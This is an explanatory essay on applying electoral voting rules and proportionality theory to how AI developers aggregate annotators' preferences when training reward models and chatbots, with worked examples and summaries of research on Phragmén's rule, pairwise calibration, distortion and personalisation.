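In elections with a threshold, voters could keep their influence by ranking several parties. If a voter's favourite misses the threshold, the vote moves to the next party on the ballot that gets in. Delemazure and colleagues compare three rules for deciding which parties get in:

- **Direct winners only** admits every party with enough first choices and then passes on the other votes once.
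- **Single transferable vote** removes the party with the fewest votes, passes on its votes and repeats this until every remaining party reaches the threshold.
- **Greedy plurality** considers parties in order of first choices and admits each one if all the parties admitted so far would still reach the threshold.

One of their examples has 15 voters and a threshold of five votes. Here the parties are called P, Q, R and S.

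| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 3 | Q, R |
| 2 | R, Q, P |
| 2 | S |
| 4 | S, Q |

Only S, with six first choices, reaches the threshold directly. Under the direct-winners-only rule, S is therefore the only party in parliament, and the nine voters who did not rank it have no representation.

Under the single transferable vote, R is eliminated first, and its two votes move to Q, which then has five. P, with four votes, is eliminated next, and its votes also move to Q. The parliament then consists of Q with nine votes and S with six, and every voter has a party in it.

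Greedy plurality admits S and then considers P, which has four first choices. R's two supporters prefer P to S, so P would have six votes and is admitted. Q can't be admitted, because R's supporters would move to it and leave P with only four votes. The three voters who ranked only Q and R have no representation.

No rule is best in every respect.

| | Direct winners only | Single transferable vote | Greedy plurality |
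|---|---|---|---|
| A large enough bloc split among similar parties gets at least one of them | No | Yes | No |
| Adding a near-copy of a party doesn't affect the others | No | Yes | No |
| Moving a party up a ballot never hurts it | Yes | No | No |
| Lowering the threshold never removes a party | Yes | Yes | No |

The single transferable vote protects supporters of small, similar parties best, but it can make a party lose its place in parliament because voters ranked it higher. In another example by Delemazure and colleagues, this happens when two voters move a party from second place to first, which changes the order of elimination. The other two rules are harder to manipulate in some realistic situations. Under the direct-winners-only rule, for instance, voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences if their first or second choice is certain to get in.

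Delemazure and colleagues applied the rules to the rankings from their survey on France's 2024 European election. The next table shows the percentage of voters without a party in the sample of 1,000 people a research company recruited.

| | Up to two choices | Any number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| First choices only, no transfer | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Direct winners only | 10.8% | 8.7% |
| Single transferable vote or greedy plurality | 9.2% | 7.2% |

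In the actual election, 12.1 percent of votes went to lists below the threshold. This is lower than the share for first choices because many people had already abandoned small lists. With transfers, participants could put a small list first and still leave fewer voters unrepresented than the real election did. The rules admitted six or seven lists, compared with seven in the real election, so parliament did not become more fragmented.

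Transfers work only if voters rank enough parties. About 40 percent of those still unrepresented in this sample had ranked only one. The politically engaged volunteers who joined through social media ranked more parties, and the single transferable vote left only 2.3 percent of them unrepresented. Ranking three parties gave nearly all of the benefit in the research company's sample, and ranking five did so among the volunteers.

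### A transfer rule for annotator groups

When a group of annotators falls below a cutoff, a developer could use a similar rule and pass its weight to the most similar group above the cutoff. This extension of the electoral proposal is untested. Suppose the cutoff is 10 percent and D agrees with C on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, more than it agrees with A or B.

| Percent of total weight | A | B | C | D |
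|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard D's weight | 53.8 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 0 |
| Transfer D's weight to C | 50 | 27 | 23 | 0 |

The transfer keeps A from gaining a majority just because D is small, so A and the other three groups remain tied when they disagree.

The order of transfers matters here, as it does in elections. Suppose the cutoff is 5 percent, and D consists of two subgroups with 4 and 3 percent that mostly agree. A rule like "direct winners only" would pass both subgroups' weight to C. A rule like the single transferable vote would pass the smaller subgroup's weight to the larger one, which would then have 7 percent, so it would stay in.

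Transferring weight can also harm the group it is meant to help. On the 20 percent of questions where D and C disagree, D's 7 points count against D's view, which would not happen if they were discarded. If D agreed with C less than half the time, D would usually be better off without the transfer. Even with 80 percent agreement, the transfer could hurt D if the remaining questions are the ones D cares about most. The developer could choose a different recipient for each topic, but 35 comparisons per topic from D would often be too few to tell which group is most similar.

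If D's judgements are reliable but too few to train a separate reward model, the developer can pool them with C's instead of transferring only D's weight. D would then supply 7 of the combined group's 23 points and still have some influence where the two disagree. Transferring weight alone makes more sense when the developer has reason to distrust D's judgements, but then the measured agreement between D and C is also suspect.

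Voters choose where their own votes go next, but under this rule the developer would choose for D. The developer could instead show D's members typical answers that each larger group prefers and ask which they would accept in place of their own.

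## Can a model's behaviour be made proportional to its annotators' views?

Quota panels and weights set each group's share of the vote before a developer merges the judgements. If the majority then wins every vote, a group with its proper share can still have no effect on the model. Peters gives the example of a pool in which 60 percent of annotators strongly dislike emojis in a chatbot's answers and 40 percent enjoy them. When annotators vote on each prompt separately, the answer without emojis always wins, so all of the merged judgements go against emojis although only 60 percent of annotators dislike them.

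If the developer tracks how each annotator has fared across prompts, as Peters proposes, a group that makes up 40 percent of annotators gets its preferred response on about 40 percent of prompts.

### Taking turns across prompts

The rule Peters proposes is based on one that Phragmén devised in 1894 for elections to the Swedish parliament. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study a version for repeated decisions. On each prompt, annotators mark the answers they approve of. Each decision adds one unit of load, which supporters of the winning answer share. If *m* supporters of an answer have a total load of *L* from earlier decisions, choosing it would bring each of them to a load of (*L* + 1)/*m*. The answer with the lowest such figure wins. A supporter whose load is already above that figure takes on no more and is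 left out of the calculation.

Suppose three annotators dislike emojis and two like them.

| Prompt | Total per supporter if "no emojis" wins | Total per supporter if "emojis" wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No emojis |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Emojis |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | No emojis |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie, broken for no emojis |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Emojis |

After five prompts, the three opponents have won three times and the two fans twice.

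When groups never approve the same answer, this rule is the D'Hondt method. If a group of *m* people has won *k* prompts, another win would bring it to (*k* + 1)/*m* wins per member. The next prompt goes to the group for which this figure is lowest, which is the group with the highest *m*/(*k* + 1). If groups A, B, C and D, with 50, 27, 16 and 7 percent of annotators, each want a different answer on every prompt, D first wins on the thirteenth. D'Hondt's size bias hardly matters here, because the rule allocates all the prompts as a single series, and over the whole series D wins on average only about a third of a prompt less than its proportional share.

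The rule also counts prompts on which everybody agrees, and this can deprive a minority of its turns. Suppose emoji prompts alternate with factual questions, and all five annotators approve the correct answer to each factual question. The load from each decision goes first to the approvers who carry the least, so the two emoji fans take on most of the load from each factual question. All five annotators then carry equal loads when the next emoji prompt arrives. The three opponents win it, because splitting the load three ways adds less to each person than splitting it two ways. The fans never win an emoji prompt, yet they approve of half of all decisions, which is more than the 40 percent they are due. A developer who wants the two sides to take turns on emojis would have to identify the contested prompts first and apply the rule only to those.

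### What the rule guarantees

Chandak and colleagues proved that Phragmén's rule protects any set of annotators who agree with one another, without anyone having to define the groups in advance. If a group's members share an approved answer on every prompt, at least one of them will approve of the winner on at least the group's share of the prompts, rounded down to a whole number. The guarantee shrinks in proportion when the group agrees less often. If D has 7 percent of annotators and they agree on half of 1,000 prompts, at least one of them will approve of the winner on at least 35 prompts.

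The words "at least one of them" weaken the guarantee, because different members may be satisfied at different times. In one of the paper's examples, six of ten annotators approve the same answer in each of ten rounds, so they deserve six wins. Phragmén's rule never chooses that answer, and each of the six approves of only five winners.

Proportional approval voting, a rule based on work by Thiele in 1895, gives a stronger guarantee that at least one member of the group will personally approve the full number of decisions. Each annotator adds 1 to a set's score for the first decision in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the rule picks the set with the highest total. The rule needs all the votes in advance, which a developer has after collecting the annotations. Finding the best set can take too long, but a faster search that improves one decision at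 a time keeps the guarantee.

A bigger problem for both rules is that annotators usually rate different prompts. The guarantees cover only prompts on which every member of a group approves a common answer, so the members must all have rated the same prompts. If a project assigns five random annotators to each prompt, a large group practically never meets this condition. A developer could train a model of each annotator's preferences and use the models' predictions as votes on every prompt, but that requires enough data from each annotator.

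Annotators can also gain by misreporting. If an answer is going to win anyway, someone who likes it can withhold their approval so that the win doesn't reduce their influence on later prompts. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule of this kind can prevent such gains.

### An experiment with self-driving cars

The best test so far uses the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each respondent in the public dataset made only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate individual model, so Chandak and colleagues trained one model for each of 197 countries. The country models then voted on 100 decisions, each with 100 options, and every model approved the option it ranked highest.

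The researchers compared three ways of deciding: choosing the option with the most votes, applying five rules that aim for proportionality, and asking a single model trained on 100 responses from each country. The single model made the same choice as simple voting in 84 percent of decisions. Under both, satisfaction was much more unequal across countries than under the proportional rules, and the least satisfied quarter of countries fared worse. Training on equal amounts of data from each country therefore did not make the single model's decisions reflect the countries' views proportionally.

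The researchers picked options on which the countries disagreed, because randomly chosen options usually produced very similar votes. So the results show what happens when views conflict, but not how often they do. The voters were models of countries, and each country had one vote regardless of its population.

Proportionality need not lower average satisfaction much. Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to real ballots from 14 counties in Colorado and one in California, where people had voted on many offices and proposals at once. Proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more evenly than the usual method and barely lowered the average.

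### Does proportionality survive training?

Peters left open whether proportional labels would keep their effect after a developer fits a reward model and trains a chatbot on it. The odds formula from the section on majorities suggests that much of the effect would disappear. Under Phragmén's rule, 60 percent of labels oppose emojis and 40 percent favour them. Which side wins a given prompt depends on whose turn it is, and this can't be inferred from the prompt. The reward model would therefore learn that people prefer answers without emojis 60 percent of the time. At a penalty weight *b* of 0.1, the trained model would then avoid emojis 98 percent of the time.

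*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single scoring rule can still be proportional in a weaker sense. The paper assumes that each type of annotator scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or friendliness. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow. If answers vary evenly in all directions, two scoring rules whose arrows are *x* degrees apart agree on which answer is better in a fraction 1 − *x*/180 of pairs, which is half of all pairs when the arrows are at right angles and none when they point in opposite directions.

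The usual way to combine the arrows is to average them, weighted by group size. Baharav and colleagues instead use the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted average of squared angles to all the arrows. They prove that under this evenness assumption, and apart from some exceptional cases, each group agrees with the result on a share of pairs at least as large as the group's share of annotators. The table shows how often each group agrees with the combined rule when groups of 60 and 40 percent differ by various angles.

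| Angle between the groups | Ordinary average: majority, minority | Angular mean: majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 81%, 69% | 80%, 70% |
| 150° | 79%, 38% | 67%, 50% |
| 180° | 100%, 0% | 60%, 40% |

The choice of mean matters only when the groups are strongly opposed. In tests on three datasets, including the Moral Machine, all the rules did well on the original data because people's weights were similar. The angular mean did clearly better than the ordinary average only after the researchers selected people who disagreed more. A voting rule that could adjust between batches of items did better still.

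Agreement on a group's share of pairs is a low standard for small groups. A random ranking agrees with every group on half of all pairs, while the standard requires only 7 percent agreement with D. Meeting it shows that the scoring rule doesn't systematically oppose D, but not that D had any influence. In the last row of the table, the angular mean reaches the required 60 and 40 percent agreement by ranking answers mostly on features that neither group cares about.

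### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Kim and colleagues aim for a model that gives each answer in proportion to the share of annotators who like it best. If 40 percent of annotators like one answer best, the model should give it about 40 percent of the time. Their method uses only the percentage of people who prefer one answer to another, so it doesn't require a record of who made each judgement. Most methods in the survey by Halpern and colleagues also use only these percentages.

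These percentages do not determine how many annotators rank each answer first. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, X, Z, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. In another population, two thirds rank them X, Y, Z and one third Z, Y, X. In both populations, two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer X to Z, and two thirds prefer Y to Z. But a third of the first population ranks Y first, while nobody in the second does.

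The percentages do set an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is a given answer. Everyone whose favourite is Y would choose it in any comparison, so their share can't exceed Y's lowest share of the votes in any comparison. Y gets only a third of the votes against X, so at most a third of people have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for every answer and scale the limits down so that they add up to 100 percent.

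| Percent | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites, first population | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Favourites, second population | 67 | 0 | 33 |
| Upper limit | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| How often the model gives the answer | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Whichever population is the real one, every group gets at least three quarters of its target share. Kim and colleagues call this property population-proportional alignment. They measure it by dividing the share each group receives by its target share and taking the lowest result, so 1 means exact proportionality and 0 means that some group gets nothing.

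With two answers, the method is exactly proportional, so the emoji example would come out at 60 to 40. In the earlier example, where 55 percent ranked X, Y, Z and 45 percent ranked Y, Z, X, the method gives X 55 percent of the time and Y 45 percent. Standard training, which follows the Borda count, gave Y almost every time.

The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Suppose there are ten answers and every comparison between two answers splits evenly. The method can do no better than giving each answer a tenth of the time. But half of the annotators might share a favourite that the other half rank last, and that answer would be given 10 percent of the time when its proportional share is 50 percent. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that no method based only on pairwise percentages can guarantee a ratio above 2/*M* for *M* answers. Their own method always reaches that level.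 This is because the limits for any two answers add up to at most 100 percent, so the limits for all *M* answers add up to at most *M*/2 times 100 percent.

### Lying about a second choice

A second property, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose 30 percent of annotators rank the answers X, Y, Z, 45 percent rank them Y, X, Z, and 25 percent rank them Z, X, Y. A standard reward model gives X the highest score, and a model trained on that reward without a penalty produces X every time. If the 45 percent falsely rank X last, Y gets the highest score and the model produces Y every time. Under the method of Kim and colleagues, the same misreporting raises Y's frequency only from 36 to 45 percent.

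In general, a group with a share *w* can't push its favourite above (1 + *w*)/2. For D, this worst-case limit is 53.5 percent, which offers little reassurance. The limit is lower when few other people would accept D's favourite. If only D's members choose it in its worst comparison, lying can't raise it above 7 percent. The property also doesn't cover false accounts, which increase a group's apparent size.

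### A dial between proportionality and majority rule

Developers may not want exact proportionality, since careless judgements would also get their share of the answers. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, *β*, that favours popular answers by multiplying each answer's upper limit *u* by e^(*βu*) before scaling. In the emoji example, the model avoids emojis 60 percent of the time when *β* is 0 and 92 percent when it is 10. At very high values of *β*, the model always gives the answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote, if there is one. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose such a winner and also guarantee every group some part of its share.

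Some electoral systems make a similar compromise. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (Scriven and Kohli, 2026) examines systems used in San Marino, Armenia and Italy that aim to ensure that some party always has a majority of seats. Supporters argue that a stable government justifies a small departure from proportionality.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on film rankings by 1,297 people and then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters. For one test, they simulated 1,000 people with different favourites among ten colours. For two others, they used an AI model to imitate a majority of 80 percent and a minority of 20 percent, who differed over how expert or how friendly answers should be. The table compares the proportional setting (*β* = 0) to RLHF without a penalty in the film test and to DPO in the other tests. The win rate is how often people would prefer the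 result to a randomly chosen film or to the original model's answer.

| Test | Win rate: proportional, standard | Lowest ratio of received to target share: proportional, standard |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 60%, 78% | 0.49, 0 |
| Colours | 62%, 86% | 0.09, 0 |
| Expertise | 76%, 77% | 0.14, 0.13 |
| Friendliness | 84%, 85% | 0.50, 0.38 |

The method did well on films, where the researchers calculated the choice probabilities directly. The language models were much less proportional than the theory guarantees. With ten colours and exact percentages, the ratio can't fall below 0.2, but errors in estimation and training left the trained model at 0.09, less than half that. With two groups, the ratio should in theory be 1, but one group in the expertise test got only about a seventh of its share.

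Part of that last shortfall may be measurement error, because an AI model judged which group each answer suited. Kim and colleagues say that accurately measuring proportionality in language models is an open problem.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also preserve disagreement among annotators by training several reward models and a separate chatbot on each. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), propose a standard for such a set. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the emoji example, three of five reward models would give higher scores to answers without emojis, and two would give higher scores to answers with them. Optimisation could then make each chatbot completely consistent without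 removing the split between them.

The set of reward models can be small even if there are millions of annotators, for the same reason that an opinion poll can be. If a developer could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen annotators, the average squared error for a pair of answers would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, where *p* is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. This is at most 1/(4*k*), so with 25 reward models, the typical gap between the models' split and the annotators' split would be at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that the number of models needed depends on the permitted error but not on the number of annotators.

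Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is much harder. They prove that no fast method exists, even for a single prompt, unless P equals NP. In practice, they train one reward model on the annotators' split, train each subsequent model on the remaining error, and adjust the models' weights after each addition. Many different sets can match the same splits, so an individual reward model needn't correspond to any real group of people.

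They tested this on four datasets with between 3,217 and 263,256 comparisons, three rated by people and one by AI models. Two to four reward models together usually matched the splits better than any single model that always picks one side could, and the gains tapered off at about six models. The reward models also ranked new answers quite differently from one another.

The single model in this comparison is easy to beat because it treats a 60 percent preference as unanimous, whereas an ordinary reward model can record the 60 percent. The stronger argument for using a set of models is that the split should survive later training. Instead of training chatbots to test this, the researchers ranked 100 existing answers to each of 50 prompts.

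### A cutoff from having few models

With *k* equally weighted models, each one represents 1/*k* of the annotators, so a much smaller group may get none. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* sets standards for replacing many rankings with *k* rankings. One standard covers groups whose members agree on which answers belong at the top. Such a group must get one of the *k* rankings if it has at least 1/*k* of the annotators, two if it has at least 2/*k*, and so on. This standard can always be met. With ten rankings, A is guaranteed five, B two, C one and D none, and the standard doesn't determine who gets the other two. D is guaranteed a ranking only when there are at least 15 rankings.

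The paper also covers a strict version of pairwise calibration, which rounds down in the same way but has to hold for every pair of answers. Meeting it with *k* rankings is not always possible when *k* is at least two and there are at least two more annotators than rankings. It can be met if, for example, the answers lie along a single scale and people prefer those closer to their own position. Picking *k* real annotators as representatives can fail to meet standards that newly constructed rankings would meet.

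Unequal weights avoid the 1/*k* limit in principle, since a reward model for D could have a weight of 7 percent. But training may never produce such a model. If D's members disagree with everyone else about a pair of answers, ignoring them adds only 0.07², or about 0.005, to the squared error. Ignoring B would add 0.073, about 15 times as much. A developer who stops adding models when the average error barely improves could therefore stop before any model represents D.

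Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the annotators, with little increase in average error. The aim is to exclude models that might endorse behaviour most people would reject. Such a rule can exclude a small group's views for the same reason that agreement filters remove annotators. If D disagrees with an otherwise united population on every question, a model of the majority's views disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 7 percent of the time, and a model of D's views does so 93 percent of the time.

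Choosing annotators at random would soften the cutoff. If a developer regularly replaced a set of four models and based each new set on four randomly chosen annotators, about a quarter of the sets would be based partly on someone from D. D would have 7 percent of the influence on average, but none most of the time.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in the data they need and in what a developer has to run afterwards.

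| Method | Data about annotators | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Phragmén's rule | Who made each judgement, and votes by the same people on many prompts | One model, if the labels keep their effect in training |
| Angular mean | A scoring rule for each type of annotator, and each type's share | One fixed scoring rule |
| Population-proportional alignment | The percentage preferring each answer in each comparison | One model that varies its answers |
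| Pairwise calibration | Several judgements of each comparison, but no identities | Several models |

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use several models. The system can show or merge all the models' answers, choose the model that suits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random for each request according to the weights. Only random choice reproduces the annotators' split over many requests, so having several models does not by itself make behaviour proportional. Random choice also requires running only one model per request, although the developer must still train and store them all.

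## Is influence in proportion to group size the right aim?

Proportional rules would give a group that makes up 7 percent of the population about 7 percent of the influence on a model. Whether it should have that much depends partly on why the developer collects feedback. Some critics would rather maximise users' average satisfaction. Others would let the model behave differently for each user, which avoids much of the problem of dividing influence between groups.

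### What annotators are for

Coyne cites InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022, as a case of annotators extending the designers' own judgement. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and agreeing with them less than 75 percent of the time counted against candidate annotators. A cutoff based on agreement makes sense for this purpose. Extending the designers' judgement also makes clear who is responsible for the result. Coyne thinks this role suits decisions about a model's tone, in which a company has a legitimate interest, but he objects that it lets a few employees decide high-impact questions for everyone.

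The case for proportional shares is most direct when annotators have authority of their own. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Nobody elected them, so their claim to decide depends on their being a random or representative sample of the public, and probably also on the developer agreeing to be bound by their decisions. If D makes up 7 percent of the population but has no place on the panel, the annotators' claim to decide is weaker for everyone and hardly holds for D.

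However, a representative panel does not guarantee proportional results. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, and that losers have more reason to accept it when they can expect to win other votes. A group that loses almost every vote cannot expect that. This is probably the best argument for making outcomes proportional as well as the panel.

When a developer uses annotators' feedback to estimate what a community thinks, the estimate should weight each group by its share of the community. The sample does not have to match those shares, because the developer can reweight the groups afterward.

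Finding harms may require a diverse panel rather than a proportional one. People often fail to foresee how a decision will hurt others whose situation they don't share. Suppose only D's members notice that a certain kind of answer is harmful, and each of them notices it half the time. A proportional panel of 20 has one or two people from D, so it finds the problem 50 to 75 percent of the time. A panel with five people from each of the four groups finds it 97 percent of the time. The developer must also keep a majority vote from discarding what D's members found.

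Once a harm is found, though, someone still has to decide what to do about it. A model that refused everything any group objected to would be of little use, so the decision requires weighing the harm to D against the benefit to others. The argument for a representative panel applies again to that decision.

The first two columns of the table give Coyne's recommendations for four questions. The third gives the consequence for group shares.

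| Question | Role of annotators | What a group is due |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement, perhaps with evidence about users' tastes | No fixed share |
| Is its advice on a medicine's dosage correct? | Evidence about facts | No share; knowledge matters |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community standards | Its share of the estimate |
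| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Its share of the panel |

### When an answer can be wrong

Suppose 20 percent of annotators believe the same wrong dose of a medicine is correct. A model that answered in proportion to the annotators' beliefs would recommend the wrong dose in a fifth of its answers. Majority voting would usually give the right dose, and a pharmacist would probably be more reliable.

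The harder problem is deciding which questions belong in this category. The question in Coyne's election example has a correct answer, but he would still let the public decide whether the model should give it, because refusing to answer also has political consequences. People with a minority view may also suspect that a developer has called a question factual in order to ignore them.

When qualified people disagree, a model's answer can include the disagreement and the reasons for it. Suppose 80 percent of experts recommend one dose and 20 percent recommend another. A model that gave users each dose in those proportions would reproduce the split over many conversations, but no user would learn from their answer that the experts disagreed.

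### The most satisfaction on average

From a welfare point of view, the value of an answer depends on how many people gain from it and how much they gain, so no group has a claim to a share of the decisions. In the example where 60 percent of annotators dislike emojis and 40 percent like them, suppose everyone cares equally. A model that never uses emojis then satisfies people 60 percent of the time on average, while a model that splits its answers 60 to 40 satisfies them only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the 40 percent care twice as much as the others, always using emojis is better than either of these policies.

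Defenders of proportionality can reply that the same people would lose every time under the welfare view. A total of people's welfare can reflect this if each further win adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. Proportional approval voting maximises a total of this kind.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single model for users with different preferences should maximise their average reward. The main reason is technical. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a developer can add any constant to all of one group's rewards without contradicting the data.

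Suppose answers X and Y are worth 3 and 1 to one group, and 0 and 1 to another. A rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward picks Y, because X leaves the second group with 0. If the developer adds 10 to both of the second group's rewards, the same rule picks X, although nobody's choices have changed. The average favours X both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. MaxMin-RLHF has it unless the developer can fix the zero point another way, such as with ratings on an absolute scale.

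The proof doesn't require equal weights. Shirali and colleagues treat them as the natural default but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The average also needs a common unit for strength of preference, which the standard model takes from how consistently people choose. An annotator who picks X over Y 95 percent of the time seems to care more than one who picks it 60 percent of the time, even if the second is less consistent only because they are rushing.

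### How much welfare standard training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short of this goal. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value a model could give its users to the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average value that was possible.

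In the model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. Users choose between two answers by the standard formula, with *d* now equal to the difference in value multiplied by a number *s*. The higher *s* is, the more reliably users pick the answer they value more.

Let *s* be 5, and suppose 20 percent of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80 percent value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When X is compared with another answer, Y, the minority picks X 99 percent of the time and the majority picks Y 62 percent of the time. Each answer therefore wins about half the comparisons, although the average value across users is 0.2 for X and only 0.08 for Y. If there are a hundred answers and all but X are like Y, the results for every pair split about evenly, and the developer can only guess which answer is best.

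Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*s*/2) × (1 + e^−*s*)/(1 − e^−*s*).

At *s* = 5, the limit on distortion is about 2.5, the same as the ratio of 0.2 to 0.08. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit by looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of all comparisons. When *s* is high, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice the limit, even if training can change the model freely.

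RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to where it started. Suppose 97 percent of users value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3 percent value only Y, at 1. The developer almost always compares X and Y with Z rather than with each other. X wins 3.2 percent of these comparisons and Y wins 3.6 percent, because of the few people who value Y, so the reward model scores Y above X. If the starting model hardly ever produces Z, and the penalty for moving away from that model keeps Z rare, training favours Y over X, even though X is worth more than six times as much to users on average.

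Standard training can thus wrongly favour a tiny minority as well as a majority. The researchers built these worst cases to test the methods, and nobody knows how close deployed models come to them.

### Knowing who made each judgement

Shirali and colleagues prove that if judgements are anonymous, no amount of data is enough to rank answers by their average reward. But a developer who knows only which pairs of judgements came from the same person can learn from them how much people differ, and use this to correct DPO approximately.

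An exact method requires one judgement from each type of user on every comparison and trains only on the comparisons where all of them agree. This works because the odds that they agree on X rather than Y are the product of each type's odds of picking X. Suppose one type picks X 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and another picks X 25 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 3. Both pick X 22.5 percent of the time and both pick Y 7.5 percent of the time, so the odds of agreeing on X are 3 to 1, which is 9 times 1/3. The logarithm of these odds is the sum of the two types' differences in reward between X and Y.

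A major drawback is that the developer discards the other 70 percent of comparisons in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no exact method that trains the model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, can use the discarded ones. They also assume that the types are equally common. A developer with groups as unequal as A and D can instead train a reward model for each group and average them, weighted by group size, but D's reward model then has too little data, as discussed earlier.

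In a test with simulated users who preferred short, medium-length or long text, the exact method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. For a language model trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent.

Even the option with the highest average value can leave most people dissatisfied. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet DPO ranks medium first because it wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons. If each user got their favourite length, the average would be 3.

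### A different model for each user

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop merging preferences wherever they can adapt a model to the individual. If 60 percent of users want direct answers and 40 percent want careful qualifications, each user can get the kind they want, regardless of group size. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a test of personalised language tasks. Developers can store each user's preferences as a small add-on to a shared model instead of keeping billions of full-sized models.

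Critics reply that a model that knows a person's habits and weaknesses can manipulate that person more effectively and may confirm whatever they already believe. Gârbacea takes these risks seriously but points out that a single model also shapes opinion. She cites research in which neutral essays on contested questions became almost 70 percent more common after people had used language models extensively.

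Adapting to groups is a middle course that requires less data about each person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that takes a user's groups into account. The groups may overlap, so a person can belong to both D and a group of older users. With enough data, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved possible for the whole population. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mix for everyone.

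Small groups are still at a disadvantage when data is scarce. The whole pool must be about seven times larger to serve D as accurately as A. Sorting users into groups also helps only if membership helps predict their preferences. When a group's members share a favourite answer, the group's distortion can fall almost to 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee is no better than for the population as a whole.

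Some behaviour has to stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea would personalise style, tone and level of detail, take precautions with sensitive or value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy, safety and protection from harm to third parties universal. Giving emojis to a user who likes them affects nobody else. But if a user from A asks for help with a message that demeans people in D, the harm falls on D, and the user's preferences are a poor guide to what the model should do.

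The groups still have to agree on these limits. Gârbacea proposes setting them through open deliberation that people can contest, which again raises the questions of who takes part and how much each group counts. Developers also need a default for new users, about whom the model has no information. Personalisation therefore means that groups have fewer questions to decide together, but these include some of the ones they disagree on most.

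### How far a model resembles a parliament

After an election, a party with 7 percent of the seats can support a budget it dislikes in return for a law it cares about, so its influence depends on how much others need its votes and on what it is willing to give up. Annotators can't trade in this way. D's members may care a great deal about harmful answers and not about emojis, but comparing responses gives them no way to trade influence over one for influence over the other. Seven percent of the places may therefore be worth less to D than 7 percent of the seats in a parliament where other parties need its votes.

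Proportional influence may be worth more to a small group when it applies to a model than when it applies to a parliament, where a small party can spend decades in opposition. A parliament passes one law for everyone, but a model gives many answers, so a developer can divide them among groups or include several views in one answer.

Electing more members of a group does not guarantee that policy will change. Kaminski reports that quotas brought more women into Argentina's parliament but had uneven effects on legislation. He also cites 2025 research that found no systematic difference in how female and male legislators with similar party positions represented women's preferences.

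Annotators don't have a mandate like a legislator's. Developers hire them, write their questions and can disregard the answers. Voters can remove a representative at the next election, but a model's users usually don't know who the annotators were. Coyne warns that a company could present its annotators as independent experts or as representatives of the public while keeping the important decisions for itself. The company would then seem to share responsibility for harmful outputs without giving up control.

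Annotator groups also differ from parties, especially when researchers define them by age or ethnicity instead of views. In *Electoral Systems*, the political scientist Horowitz (2003) distinguishes proportionality between parties from proportionality between such groups, and calls the assumption behind the second debatable. If 60 percent of D's members want stricter limits on harmful content and 45 percent of everyone else does, leaving D out lowers overall support only from 46 to 45 percent. The other 40 percent of D's members may feel better represented by people in A. Groups based on patterns of judgement are more like parties.

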